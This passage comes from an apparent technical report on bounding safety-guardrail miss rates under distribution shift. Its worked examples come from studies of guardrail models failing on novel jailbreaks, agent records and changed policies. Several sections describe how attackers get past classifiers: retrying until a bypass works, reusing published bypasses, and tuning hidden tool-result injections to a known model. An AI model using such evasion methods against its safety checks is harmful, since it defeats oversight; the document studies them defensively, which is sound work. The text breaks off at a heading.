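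*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius by how often the resulting bound covers the average loss on batches of data, without measuring distances between datasets. The paper cautions that covering a batch's average is different from covering the population's, since a small batch can have a high average loss by chance.

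For a single guardrail and a divergence ball, this method returns a miss rate the evaluator already had. If the tested miss rate was 1% and 19 of 20 later batches had miss rates of at most 3%, the chosen chi-square radius is 0.040, which gives a worst case of 3%. The radius is more useful for a different classifier, where the result depends on the choice of distance. With a tested miss rate of 0.5%, the worst case is 1.9% under chi-square, 1.5% under the matching density ratio of 3, and 2.5% under the matching total variation radius of 0.02.

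### Known changes in class proportions

Sometimes the evaluator knows how the mix of categories will change. Weber and colleagues show that if nothing changes within a category, the Hellinger distance depends only on the old shares *P*(*k*) and the new shares *Q*(*k*):

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{P(k)}-\sqrt{Q(k)}\big)^2} = \sqrt{1-\sum_k\sqrt{P(k)\,Q(k)}}.$$

Suppose harmful traffic changes as follows:

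| Category | Old share | New share | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% | 40% | 0.5% |
| Harassment | 30% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Self-harm | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Weapons | 5% | 15% | 9% |

The overall miss rate was 1%. The Hellinger distance is 0.127, and the worst-case miss rate over all shifts of that size is 7.7%. But the evaluator can instead average the four miss rates, weighted by the new shares, which gives 1.85%.

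The formula is therefore more useful when the evaluator knows the size of a change but not its direction. If the mix has never moved by more than 0.127 in a quarter, 0.127 is a candidate for the radius. The formula also allows for new categories. If one grows from nothing to 5% of harmful traffic while the others keep their relative shares, the distance is 0.159, but the density ratio is infinite.

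### Unlabelled deployment inputs

A developer usually has plenty of real traffic but few labels for it. If labels depend on inputs in the same way before and after a shift, the distance between the two joint distributions of inputs and labels equals the distance between the two input distributions, so unlabelled samples are in principle enough to estimate it. Weber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that estimating this distance in practice "remains largely an open problem", despite some first steps.

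Later work shows that unlabelled inputs only partly determine how large the set should be. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* estimates the change in inputs from data, but has to assume a radius for the change in how labels depend on the inputs. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence between input distributions is only a lower bound on the radius, because the full divergence also depends on unobserved labels.

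*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a bound that needs no target labels. The method computes each unlabelled input's score under every possible label, and the true score must lie between the lowest and the highest. According to the paper, such bounds may be relatively loose without some knowledge of the shift. For a guardrail they would be very loose, because any prompt that passed could be harmful and therefore a miss.

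The problem is worse when harmful inputs are rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is harmful, both before and after the shift. Replacing every harmful prompt with a new one then moves the distribution of all traffic by only 0.001 in total variation distance. An estimate of that distance that is accurate to within 0.01 therefore cannot bound the shift among harmful prompts. To bound it, the evaluator needs a sample of harmful deployment prompts, and collecting one requires labels.

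A moment set is easier to calibrate, because estimating a mean and covariance takes far less data than estimating a density. Kostin and colleagues note that in their linear model, unlabelled target inputs directly give a bound on the second moment of the shift. But estimating the moments of a guardrail's scores on *harmful* traffic requires knowing which inputs are harmful.

### How large a shift would break the limit?

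An evaluator who can't justify a radius can instead ask for the smallest shift that could push the failure rate past a limit. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call this quantity stability. They argue that engineers find it easier to decide how much error to tolerate than how many nats of divergence to expect. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also describes such measures as more intuitive than a preset radius.

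For a pass-or-fail loss, the answer comes from the two-number formula. The smallest divergence that can raise a miss rate from *p* to *q* is

$$\rho(p\to q) = p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right).$$

The middle column below gives this tolerance radius for a rise from 1% to 5%. The last column measures the change in mix from the weapons example.

| Distance | Smallest shift that can raise 1% to 5% | Size of the change in mix |
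|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Density ratio | 5 | 3 |
| Chi-square | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.041 nats | 0.076 nats |
| Hellinger | 0.089 | 0.127 |

A shift is safe if any one of these distances is below its tolerance, because each row gives a valid guarantee by itself. The change in mix exceeds four of the five tolerances, but no category becomes more than three times as common, so the miss rate cannot exceed 3%. Exceeding a tolerance shows only that *some* shift of that size would push the miss rate above the limit.

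According to the first two rows, the miss rate can exceed 5% only if at least 4% of harmful traffic changes and some prompts become at least five times as common. People who know the traffic can judge whether such changes are likely. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) notes that sensitivity analysis often limits the density ratio from below as well. In this example, a lower limit of 0.96 would also be enough, because if no prompt loses more than 4% of its frequency, at most 4% of harmful traffic can shift to prompts the classifier misses.

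Kullback-Leibler divergence can be read as a measure of surprise. The chance that *m* independent prompts from the tested source show a miss rate of 5% or more is at most e^(−0.041*m*), which falls below 5% at about 73 prompts. So the smallest dangerous shift is not large, and it would become noticeable in fewer than a hundred labelled harmful prompts.

Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to sensitivity analysis in medicine. Researchers accepted that smoking causes lung cancer partly because a hidden factor would have needed an implausibly strong effect to account for the data. The comparison is helpful, but the evaluator still has to judge what is plausible. Asking the inverse question lets the evaluator put off choosing a radius until there is a specific number to debate.

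If a jailbreak had no chance of appearing in the test, any deployment distribution that includes it exceeds the Kullback-Leibler tolerance, however rare the jailbreak is. Namkoong and colleagues say that excluding such distributions matters little in practice for real-valued losses with long, continuous tails. That reassurance does not carry over to distributions of prompts, so total variation is the safer distance for this threat.

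If the loss is pass-or-fail, the tolerance radius also cannot rank two classifiers differently from an ordinary test, because it depends only on *p* once the limit is fixed. Namkoong and colleagues compared two healthcare models that had nearly identical average performance on 2015 data but diverged dramatically in later years. Their measure could distinguish such models because the loss it uses can be the expected error given a set of variables, and that expected error can take many values.

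### Sampling error in the tolerance

Replacing *p* with its Clopper-Pearson upper limit *U* gives a tolerance that is too high in at most 5% of tests. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, the replacement lowers the chi-square tolerance from 0.16 to 0.13 when the classifier missed 100 of 10,000 prompts, and to 0.0003, which allows almost no shift, when it missed 1 of 100.

If a test has no misses and the evaluator puts *p* = 0 into the formula, the chi-square tolerance is infinite. For a test with 3,000 prompts, using *U* in place of *p* gives a tolerance of 2.4.

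Stability is harder to estimate when severity scores have no maximum. Namkoong and colleagues prove that for a class of scores with tails like a gamma distribution, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√*n* for moderate limits but more slowly for high ones. No estimator can avoid the slower rate, because stability at high limits depends on extreme scores that rarely appear in a sample.

### Reweighting and rewording together

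Real shifts can make old prompts more common and also change their wording. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend the inverse question to both at once. They charge θ₁ per unit of movement and θ₂ per unit of reweighting. With a pass-or-fail loss and Kullback-Leibler reweighting, the cheapest shift that reaches a failure rate of *q* costs

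$$\max_{h\ge0}\Big\{hq-\theta_2\ln \mathbb{E}_P\Big[e^{\max(0,\,h-\theta_1 d(X))/\theta_2}\Big]\Big\},$$

where *d*(*X*) is the cost of moving an input to the nearest failure. The evaluator only has to search over *h*.

The guardrail in the transport example missed 2 of 100 prompts and caught the rest, five at distances of 0.1 to 0.5 and 93 at distance 1. Raising its miss rate to 5% requires a shift of size 0.016 by reweighting alone or 0.006 by movement alone. If θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, a combination of the two requires only 0.0048. The combination makes the two missed prompts about a third more common and moves the two nearest caught prompts, plus a small part of the third's weight, across the boundary. An evaluator who checked the two kinds of shift separately would therefore overestimate the guardrail's tolerance.

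θ₁ and θ₂ are difficult to choose because they determine how many nats count as equivalent to a given distance. Blanchet and colleagues suggest varying them to see how a model responds to different kinds of shift. That seems sensible, but it produces a range of answers instead of one.

### Setting the threshold by a stricter rate

A developer who settles on a radius can use it to set the classifier's threshold, by holding the nominal failure rate to a stricter level than the target ε. Heinlein and colleagues call this the perturbed risk level. It is the highest nominal probability *p* that keeps the worst case within ε for any event. For a density-ratio limit *k*, it is ε/*k*, and for a total-variation radius ρ, it is ε − ρ. For the other distances, the developer has to set the worst-case formula equal to ε and solve for *p*.

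| Target for the worst case | Density ratio, *k* = 5 | Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | Kullback-Leibler, ρ = 0.1 | Hellinger, ρ = 0.1 | Total variation, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.27% | 0.70% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.084% | 0.000017% | impossible | impossible |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001% | practically 0% | impossible | impossible |

The columns differ because the distances limit the growth of rare events' probabilities differently. A density-ratio limit caps that growth at the same factor for every event, so a target ten times lower needs a nominal rate ten times lower. Chi-square allows a rare event's probability to grow by a much larger factor, and the permitted nominal rate is roughly ε²/ρ when ε is far below ρ. For Kullback-Leibler, the permitted rate is close to ε·e^(−1−ρ/ε), which falls much faster than the target. Hellinger and total variation have the floors described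 earlier, so even a perfect classifier cannot meet a target below those floors.

Heinlein and colleagues reported a zero for Kullback-Leibler in their comparison because, at a target of 1% and a radius of 0.19, the formula allows a nominal rate of only about 2 in 100 billion, which is positive but too small to be useful.

The developer can then choose the threshold from calibration scores. Suppose the target is 1% and *k* = 5, so the nominal miss rate must be at most 0.2%. With 1,497 independent harmful prompts, the developer sets the threshold just below the lowest score. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.2% is then at most 0.998^1,497, or 5%. With 10,000 prompts, the developer can set the threshold just below the thirteenth-lowest score, which misses 12 of the prompts but causes fewer false alarms. Neither rule needs a separate test set if the developer fixes the rule before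 seeing the scores.

Heinlein and colleagues tested this kind of guarantee on a simulated control system. They chose control inputs using 1,000 samples of a disturbance spread evenly over a square, then drew the real disturbances only from regions near the square's corners, where they were four times as likely as before. Over 800 repetitions, the bound slightly overestimated the rate of violations and closely predicted its distribution. The shift had exactly the density ratio they assumed, so the experiment supports the formula but does not show how to find *k*.

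### Shifts that nobody has tested

Even an evaluator who knows the size of a future shift may not know the classifier's miss rate under it. Suppose a guardrail's tests cover English and French, and the worst mix of the two gives a miss rate of 3%. If 5% of harmful traffic could arrive in a language absent from the tests, the worst case is

$$0.95 \times 3\% + 0.05\,u,$$

where *u* is the highest miss rate that the evidence allows in the new language. With no evidence, *u* is 100% and the worst case is 7.85%. If the evaluator assumes that *u* is at most 20%, it is 3.85%.

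Kostin and colleagues call a robust risk partially identified when the data narrow it down to a set of values. They study a linear model that predicts a number from several inputs and suffers a squared error. Training data come from several environments, each of which shifts the inputs, and reveal the true relationship only along the directions in which the environments differed. Their worst-case robust risk takes the maximum over every possible shift and also over every relationship that fits the data. For a predictor with weights β, it is

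$$\gamma'\big(C+\|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta_S-\beta)^\top M\,(\beta_S-\beta)+\text{error without a shift}.$$

The first term covers shifts of strength γ′ in new directions, which form the columns of *R*. The second covers shifts of strength γ in directions seen in training, which *M* describes, and β_S is the part of the relationship that the data identify. *C* is an assumed limit on the part that the data leave open, and without such a limit the risk can be infinite. If *C* = 1 and the predictor's weights in the new directions have length 0.5, each unit of γ′ adds 2.25 to the risk, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores those directions.

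The best achievable risk levels off as shifts in familiar directions grow, but it keeps growing linearly with shifts in new directions, whatever the training method. Kostin and colleagues also tested methods on 28 prediction problems using gene-expression data, where the environments were experiments that switched off particular genes. As more of the test data came from unseen environments, existing robust methods fell further behind a method that accounted for partial identification.

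The distinction between familiar and new directions also applies to a guardrail, although the formula doesn't, because a guardrail is not linear and its failure rate can't exceed 100%. The distinction affects how an evaluator should allocate a testing budget. More English prompts would not reduce *u*. If the classifier caught all of about 300 harmful prompts in the new language, *u* would fall to 1% with 95% confidence, and the worst case would fall from 7.85% to 2.9%.

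## Where do the guarantees break down in deployment?

A worst-case bound holds for every distribution in the ambiguity set. If a classifier's failure rate exceeds its bound, either the deployment distribution lies outside the set or the failure rate used to compute the bound was too low. Recent tests of guardrail models probably include examples of both, and some of the failure rates are far above the bounds that the radii used so far would give.

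### A fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published datasets. The other 145 were new, and about half of the new ones present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. All nine guardrails for which Young gives both figures were less accurate on the new prompts. These are six of them:

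| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard missed between 9% and 10% of the public harmful prompts and between 64% and 71% of the new ones, so its accuracy didn't fall just because the mix of prompts changed. The public prompts include about 500 harmless ones, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, and that change alone could lower the accuracy of a guardrail that was good at passing harmless prompts and bad at catching harmful ones. The miss rates are ranges because they are calculated from totals. Qwen3Guard caught 767 (82.0%) of all 935 harmful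 prompts and gave the right verdict on 49 of the new prompts, at most 10 of which were harmless.

The next table treats the fall as a rise in the error rate from 9.0% to 66.2%. It shows the worst-case error rate under each radius from the earlier examples, how large each radius would have had to be to cover the rise, and the worst-case miss rate at that larger radius for a guardrail with a tested miss rate of 1%.

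| Ambiguity set | Radius used earlier | Highest error rate it allows | Radius needed for 66.2% | *R* at that radius if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 5 | 45% | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 18% | 4.0 | 21% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.1 nats | 24% | 0.99 nats | 35% |
| Hellinger | 0.1 | 19% | 0.45 | 46% |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 14% | 0.57 | 58% |

An evaluator who had chosen a Hellinger radius of 0.1 would have promised an error rate of at most about 19%, less than a third of what Young measured. The radii in the fourth column are minimums because they are calculated from the verdicts alone, and the distance between the two distributions of prompts is at least as large.

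There are good reasons not to adopt these radii as standard values. With 145 prompts, Young puts the margin of error at about 8 points. If the true error rate on such prompts were 58%, the radii would fall to 0.49 for total variation, 0.76 nats for Kullback-Leibler and 0.39 for Hellinger, all still well above the earlier ones. More seriously, Young designed the study alone and acknowledges a possible bias towards kinds of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Real harmful traffic would include some of these attacks, but presumably other prompts too. The paper's dataset table also contains a bookkeeping error. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 harmless ones more than the stated total of 1,445, and the accuracies reported for Qwen3Guard fit the stated total.

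Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, which a Hellinger radius of 0.1 would have covered. But that fall is within the margin of error, and the model started from an error rate of 44%. Some of those errors are also not ordinary misses. The model let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts, yet Young counts only 49.9% as caught. It apparently gave no usable verdict on most of the rest, and in 11.1% of cases it wrote a substantive reply to the request instead of classifying it. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether such an output counts as a failure, because the formulas accept only failures and successes.

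### Inputs outside the tested support

Many of Young's new prompts probably had no chance of appearing in the public datasets. If so, the density-ratio, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets exclude the new distribution at every finite radius, and their entries in the table only describe the change in the error rate.

Total variation, Hellinger and contamination sets cover new prompts, but only by assuming that the classifier fails on all of them. A Wasserstein ball is less pessimistic about small changes in wording, but it helps little with requests in an entirely new format. A moment set covers new prompts only if the scores keep the same mean and spread, which a large group of new misses would normally change.

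Real guardrails can come close to the worst-case assumption that a classifier fails on every new input. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several guardrails on ATBench, a collection of long records of AI agents' tool use. On F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe inputs that are flagged, Qwen3Guard-4B scored 8.3 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 7.3. F1 alone doesn't determine the miss rate, but if at least half of Qwen3Guard's flags were correct, it missed more than 95% of the unsafe records. This is a harsh test because both guardrails were designed for prompts and replies, but developers may well be tempted to use them on agents. AgentDoG-4B, a guardrail made for records of agents' actions, scored 71.1.

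How often new kinds of harmful input appear depends on the product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production. Some of the new threats were familiar requests in an unfamiliar form, and others were harms that the guardrail had never learned, such as help with gambling. Sangfor confirmed 15 new threats in two months, about one every four days, and its system dealt with 14 of them. Updating the guardrail by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat. An automated process now takes 16 to 24 hours.

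Figures like these can help set the share ε in a contamination set. Suppose that a new threat appears every four days, and that each one makes up 2% of harmful traffic and gets past the guardrail until the next update. If an update takes ten days, 2.5 threats are open at any time on average, and ε is 5%. If it takes one day, ε is 0.5%. Both update times leave out the time before anyone notices a threat, which has to be added and may be much longer than the update for some threats.

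### A changed definition of harm

The miss rate depends on the policy that defines which inputs are harmful, and tests usually hold that policy fixed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) points out that earlier tests don't show whether a guardrail can change its verdict on the same image when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives Llama Guard as an example from text. Meta's early version used six categories of harm and a later one used thirteen, and developers trained and tested each version under its own policy.

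An evaluator who pools test sets from several sources can mix definitions of harm without noticing. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a benchmark of 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 unsafe categories, partly because existing datasets define harm inconsistently. A miss rate measured on a pool of such datasets is an average over several policies, which may not include the deployer's own.

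The effect of a policy change on the bound depends on whether the change removes or adds categories of harm. If the new policy drops categories that made up half of the harmful test prompts, the remaining prompts become at most twice as common among harmful ones. A density ratio of 2 covers this shift, so a tested miss rate of 1% can rise to at most 2%. The evaluator can also recalculate the miss rate without the dropped categories.

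If the new policy forbids more, the evaluator can treat the newly forbidden prompts like prompts in an untested language. If the worst-case miss rate for the old categories is 4.1%, and the newly forbidden prompts make up 10% of harmful traffic and could all be missed, the overall worst case is 13.7%. Total variation and contamination sets cover the change if their radius is at least 0.1, but density-ratio, chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets don't.

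A value of *u* near 100% is realistic if the guardrail learned to pass exactly these prompts. Pham and colleagues include PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark in which the guardrail has to apply a policy supplied from outside. Qwen3Guard-4B had an F1 of 8.0 on it, compared with 87.6 for PolicyGuard-4B, which was built for the task. On DynaBench, which also uses outside policies, Qwen3Guard-4B scored 70.4 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 13.2. Guardrails evidently differ a lot in how well they follow an unfamiliar policy, so a default value for *u* would be hard to defend. But the evaluator usually knows when the policy changed and what it now forbids, and can measure *u* by relabelling old prompts.

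Different definitions of what counts as harmful may also explain part of Qwen3Guard's fall. One of Young's published examples is a plausible question from a supplier about getting access to a company's database. A guardrail's own policy might allow that question, and Young would then count passing it as a miss even though the guardrail had applied its policy correctly. Young reports near-perfect agreement between annotators on the new prompts, but they could all be applying a stricter policy than the guardrail's.

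### Users who adapt to the classifier

All of the ambiguity sets describe a deployment distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier. But people who want a harmful answer try another prompt when the classifier blocks one, so the distribution of prompts depends on what the classifier blocks.

Retrying raises a user's chance of getting past a classifier even without distribution shift. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful prompts and a user's attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 63%. The tested miss rate of 1% is still correct for a single prompt, but it understates the chance that a user who keeps trying will succeed.

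The distribution shifts when a user finds a bypass and keeps using it. At a miss rate of *p* = 1%, finding one takes 100 attempts on average, including the successful one. If the user then sends it another 100 times, 101 of the 200 prompts are misses, a rate of about 50%. An uncertainty set needs a density ratio of about 50 or a chi-square radius of about 25 to include this distribution. If every harmful prompt is a known bypass, the miss rate is 100%, and any set that includes this distribution has a bound of 100%. Including it requires a density ratio of 100, a chi-square radius of 99, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 4.6 nats or a Hellinger radius of 0.95.

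A contamination set gives a useful bound if only some users adapt. Let ε be the share of harmful traffic that comes from these users, and assume that all of it gets through. With ε = 5%, this gives the 5.95% bound from the earlier example. But ε can be large even if few users adapt, because one person with a script can send a large part of the traffic.

Another option is to assume that no user will spend more than δ minutes on a prompt. The type-∞ transport formula then applies, with distance measured in minutes, and the worst case is the share of harmful prompts that someone could get past the classifier within that time. This share depends on what people already know. Once somebody publishes a bypass, everyone else can copy it in seconds, so distances measured beforehand are far too large.

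If users can only switch between known kinds of prompt, a group bound works. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that Llama Guard missed 2.6% of plain harmful requests, 71.1% of jailbreaks and 84.8% of attempts to extract hidden system information. In a test where 95% of harmful prompts are plain and 5% are jailbreaks, the miss rate would be 6.0%. If all users then switched to jailbreaks, it would rise to 71.1%, which is also the group bound. A density-ratio set that allows the same switch needs *k* = 20, and its bound is 100%.

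The 71.1% figure still comes from a fixed collection of jailbreaks. Users who adapt their prompts to Llama Guard could get past it more often, and Fomin says the study doesn't measure this. The study cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing which model they are attacking. They studied how often language models detected malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The attacker picked the wording that the model detected least often in one set of runs, and the researchers then tested that wording in other runs, so the gain could not come from picking a lucky result. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell by 19.6 points when the attacker knew which model it was. The other models' rates didn't change, though they had little room to fall.

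A radius of allowed shift estimated from past traffic is unreliable for a new classifier, because the users in that traffic were responding to the old one. If the new classifier misses half as many attacks, users may search twice as long for one that gets through, or switch to a different kind of attack.

Bhatti and Vaddina also estimated how the change in recognition would affect actual harm, assuming that flagged tasks go to a second model. The same attack raised estimated harm with some second models and lowered it with others. A bound on a classifier's miss rate therefore doesn't bound the harm done by the whole system unless the evaluator also knows what happens after each verdict.

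### When harmful and harmless inputs look alike to the model

A classifier's final layer can separate harmful from harmless inputs only if the model represents them differently. If *T* is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, every possible final layer satisfies

$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \ge 1 - T.$$

With *T* = 0.8, a classifier that misses 1% of harmful inputs must raise a false alarm on at least 19% of harmless ones.

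When harmful and benign prompts overlap near the decision boundary, Wasserstein and moment bounds remain valid but can be too high to be useful. Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of harmful test prompts and another 20% lie 0.05 from the boundary. A type-1 Wasserstein radius of 0.01 is enough to move all of that 20% across, so the worst-case miss rate is 21%. If the mean score on harmful prompts is half a standard deviation above the threshold, Cantelli's upper bound on the miss rate is 80%. Distances from the boundary don't affect bounds based on divergence balls, so those bounds don't show the problem.

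Pham and colleagues plotted the representations of Qwen3Guard-0.6B and found that it separated safe from unsafe prompts and replies reasonably well, but that safe and unsafe examples were mixed together in longer conversations and agent records. They then trained the model further on 1,000 cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and two kinds of agent record. This pulled versions of the same case together, raising the share of inputs whose nearest neighbour was another version of the same case from 3% to 43%.

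| Test | Qwen3Guard-0.6B, F1 | After further training, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard prompts | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| ATBench (agent records) | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (outside policies) | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (outside policies) | 56.7 | 74.9 |

The two versions of the classifier differ by at most about one point on eight ordinary tests of prompts and replies. An evaluator with only those results would give both nearly the same worst-case failure rate over any divergence ball, yet the improved version is 45 points better on average on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. It was trained on synthetic data that included agent records, so it was better prepared for ATBench. Pham and colleagues don't claim that it would cope with entirely new kinds of harm.

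Overlap can occur within a single format too. The box that Kezins and colleagues drew around GPT-2's representations of harmful examples had a precision of 56%, so at least 44 of the 100 benign test examples fell inside it. A classifier can be certified as safe over the whole of such a region only if it also flags the harmless inputs inside. BERT's box contained almost no benign examples, so the problem depends on the model as well as the data.

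Fomin found that harm is also entangled with the source of a prompt. Simple classifiers identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, using a language model's activations. Removing the directions that identified the dataset raised accuracy on one unseen dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. A classifier that relies on such directions may have learned to recognize a particular collection of attacks, in which case its large margins on that collection are poor evidence about attacks from elsewhere.

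### Test prompts seen in training

The remaining breakdown is benchmark contamination, which affects *p* itself and is unrelated to contamination sets. It occurs when the classifier's training data includes test prompts. The classifier may then catch those prompts because it has memorised them.

Suppose a share *c* of the harmful test prompts were in the training data. Even if the classifier caught all of those, the prompts it had not seen account for every miss, so

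$$p_{\text{unseen}} \le \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-c}.$$

This is the density-ratio formula with *k* = 1/(1 − *c*), because the unseen prompts are a subpopulation of the test. If half of the test prompts were in the training data, a measured miss rate of 1% could be 2% on the unseen prompts. If nine-tenths were, it could be 10%. The sample also shrinks, as it does with near-duplicates, because only the unseen prompts count towards it. If *c* could be 100%, the test gives no information about unseen prompts, and no choice of ambiguity set can change that.

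Contamination alone could explain Qwen3Guard's results if about 85% of the public harmful prompts were in its training data. This estimate assumes that the model caught every public harmful prompt it had seen in training and did as badly on the others as on Young's new ones. That much overlap is possible for well-known jailbreak collections from 2022 and 2023. But the new prompts are also subtler than the public ones, and Young says the study cannot separate memorisation from distribution shift or overfitting to a style of prompt.

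Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardNet* that ProtectAI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on their own 50-item test, which overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They interpret the difference as evidence of memorisation.

Fomin's results suggest a simpler explanation. In that study, the same detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests, the kind JBB-Behaviors contains. ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injections, which are instructions that try to take over a model, so it may never have been meant to flag direct requests for something harmful. If so, the fall to zero reflects a changed definition of harm. Memorisation could still have helped on the 50 items, but the comparison doesn't show that it did. Even a perfect result on so few items is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%.

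The F1 score of zero needs careful interpretation. Neves and colleagues describe their F1 scores as the best over many thresholds, but flagging all 200 requests would already give 0.667, so their search can't have included a threshold low enough to flag everything. Their own system's 0.714 on this benchmark is only slightly better than flagging every request.

Developers can search for overlap between training and test data, but the search can miss some of it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares current guardrails and marks two scores of an NVIDIA model as possibly inflated by leaked test data. It also warns that low measured overlap doesn't establish that a test is independent of the training data, because its own search covered only one language. Such a search could miss a translated copy of a test prompt.

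A test set that shares no prompts with the training data can still overstate a classifier's performance if both come from the same sources. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from datasets used in training, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Three other language models showed similar or larger gaps, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

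Individual datasets differ widely from the average. On mosscap, which contains only attacks, the miss rate on held-out prompts was 0.5% when the dataset was included in training and 20.6% when it was left out. A worst-case bound would need a Hellinger radius of 0.28 to cover this 41-fold increase. On the safeguard dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. These comparisons involve retrained classifiers and somewhat different samples, so the radius is only a rough guide for a fixed guardrail. Still, an evaluator whose test data come from the developer's own sources should probably expect a gap of this kind.

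Choosing a model by its test results has a similar effect, and Bhatti and Vaddina show that it is worse under shift. They took the harm rates of 44 language models and compared the model that was safest on the evaluation data with the one an operator would have picked using other data. When both sets of data had the same mix of harm categories, the operator's choice produced harmful output about 3 percentage points more often. When the evaluation used categories absent from the operator's data, the difference was 11 points, with average harm rates of 11.3% for the operator's choice and zero for the best model in hindsight. A guardrail that looks best on one set of harms may likewise owe some of its low miss rate to that set.

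New prompts avoid most of these problems if the evaluator writes them after the developer has finished training, they come from a different source than the training data, and nobody publishes them before the test. They are useful for only a limited time, because any prompt later published or sent to the developer may end up in the training data for the next version.

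## Can monitoring show that a guarantee no longer applies?

If the deployment distribution leaves the ambiguity set, the classifier still returns scores, with no warning that the bound no longer applies. A developer could detect a higher failure rate from labels, but in production these usually arrive late or not at all. Scores are available for every input, so the developer can compare recent scores with those from the test. A large difference can prove that the assumed radius is too small, but the comparison can't prove that it is large enough.

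### What an alarm proves

The usual measure for this comparison is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. For every cut-off *x*, take the share of test scores at or below *x* and the share of recent scores at or below *x*. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \sup_x |F_Q(x)-F_P(x)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because total variation is the largest difference in probability over all events, and "the score is at most *x*" is one such event. If *D* is above 0.05, a total variation radius of 0.05 is too small.

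The developer has only samples, so *D* is uncertain. With *n* test scores and *w* recent ones, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality keeps the sampling error, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2w}}.$$

With 10,000 test scores, 1,000 recent scores and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 0.062. An observed distance of 0.15 then shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.088. With only 100 recent scores, the allowance is 0.16, so an observed distance of 0.15 is too small to show any shift.

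The two-number formula also converts a KS distance into a minimum radius for each of the other divergence balls. A true distance of 0.3 rules out chi-square radii below 0.36, Kullback-Leibler radii below 0.18 nats, Hellinger radii below 0.21 and density-ratio limits below 1.43.

All of these are lower limits on the shift, but a guarantee requires an upper limit. If a new disguise makes harmful prompts score as low as ordinary questions, the distribution of scores may barely change while the miss rate rises sharply. The KS distance can also be small when the scores have changed completely. For example, if every test score is an odd number of hundredths and every recent score is an even number, the total variation distance is 1, but the KS distance can be only 0.02.

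A large distance can also occur when the guarantee still applies. A bound on the miss rate assumes a ball around the *harmful* prompts, but the monitor measures all traffic. If harmful prompts grow from 1% to 20% of traffic and nothing else changes, the distribution of scores can shift by up to 0.19. A shift that large rules out a radius of 0.05 for all traffic, but the harmful prompts themselves are distributed as before, so the miss rate is the same and the bound still applies.

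### A test on 800 simulated streams

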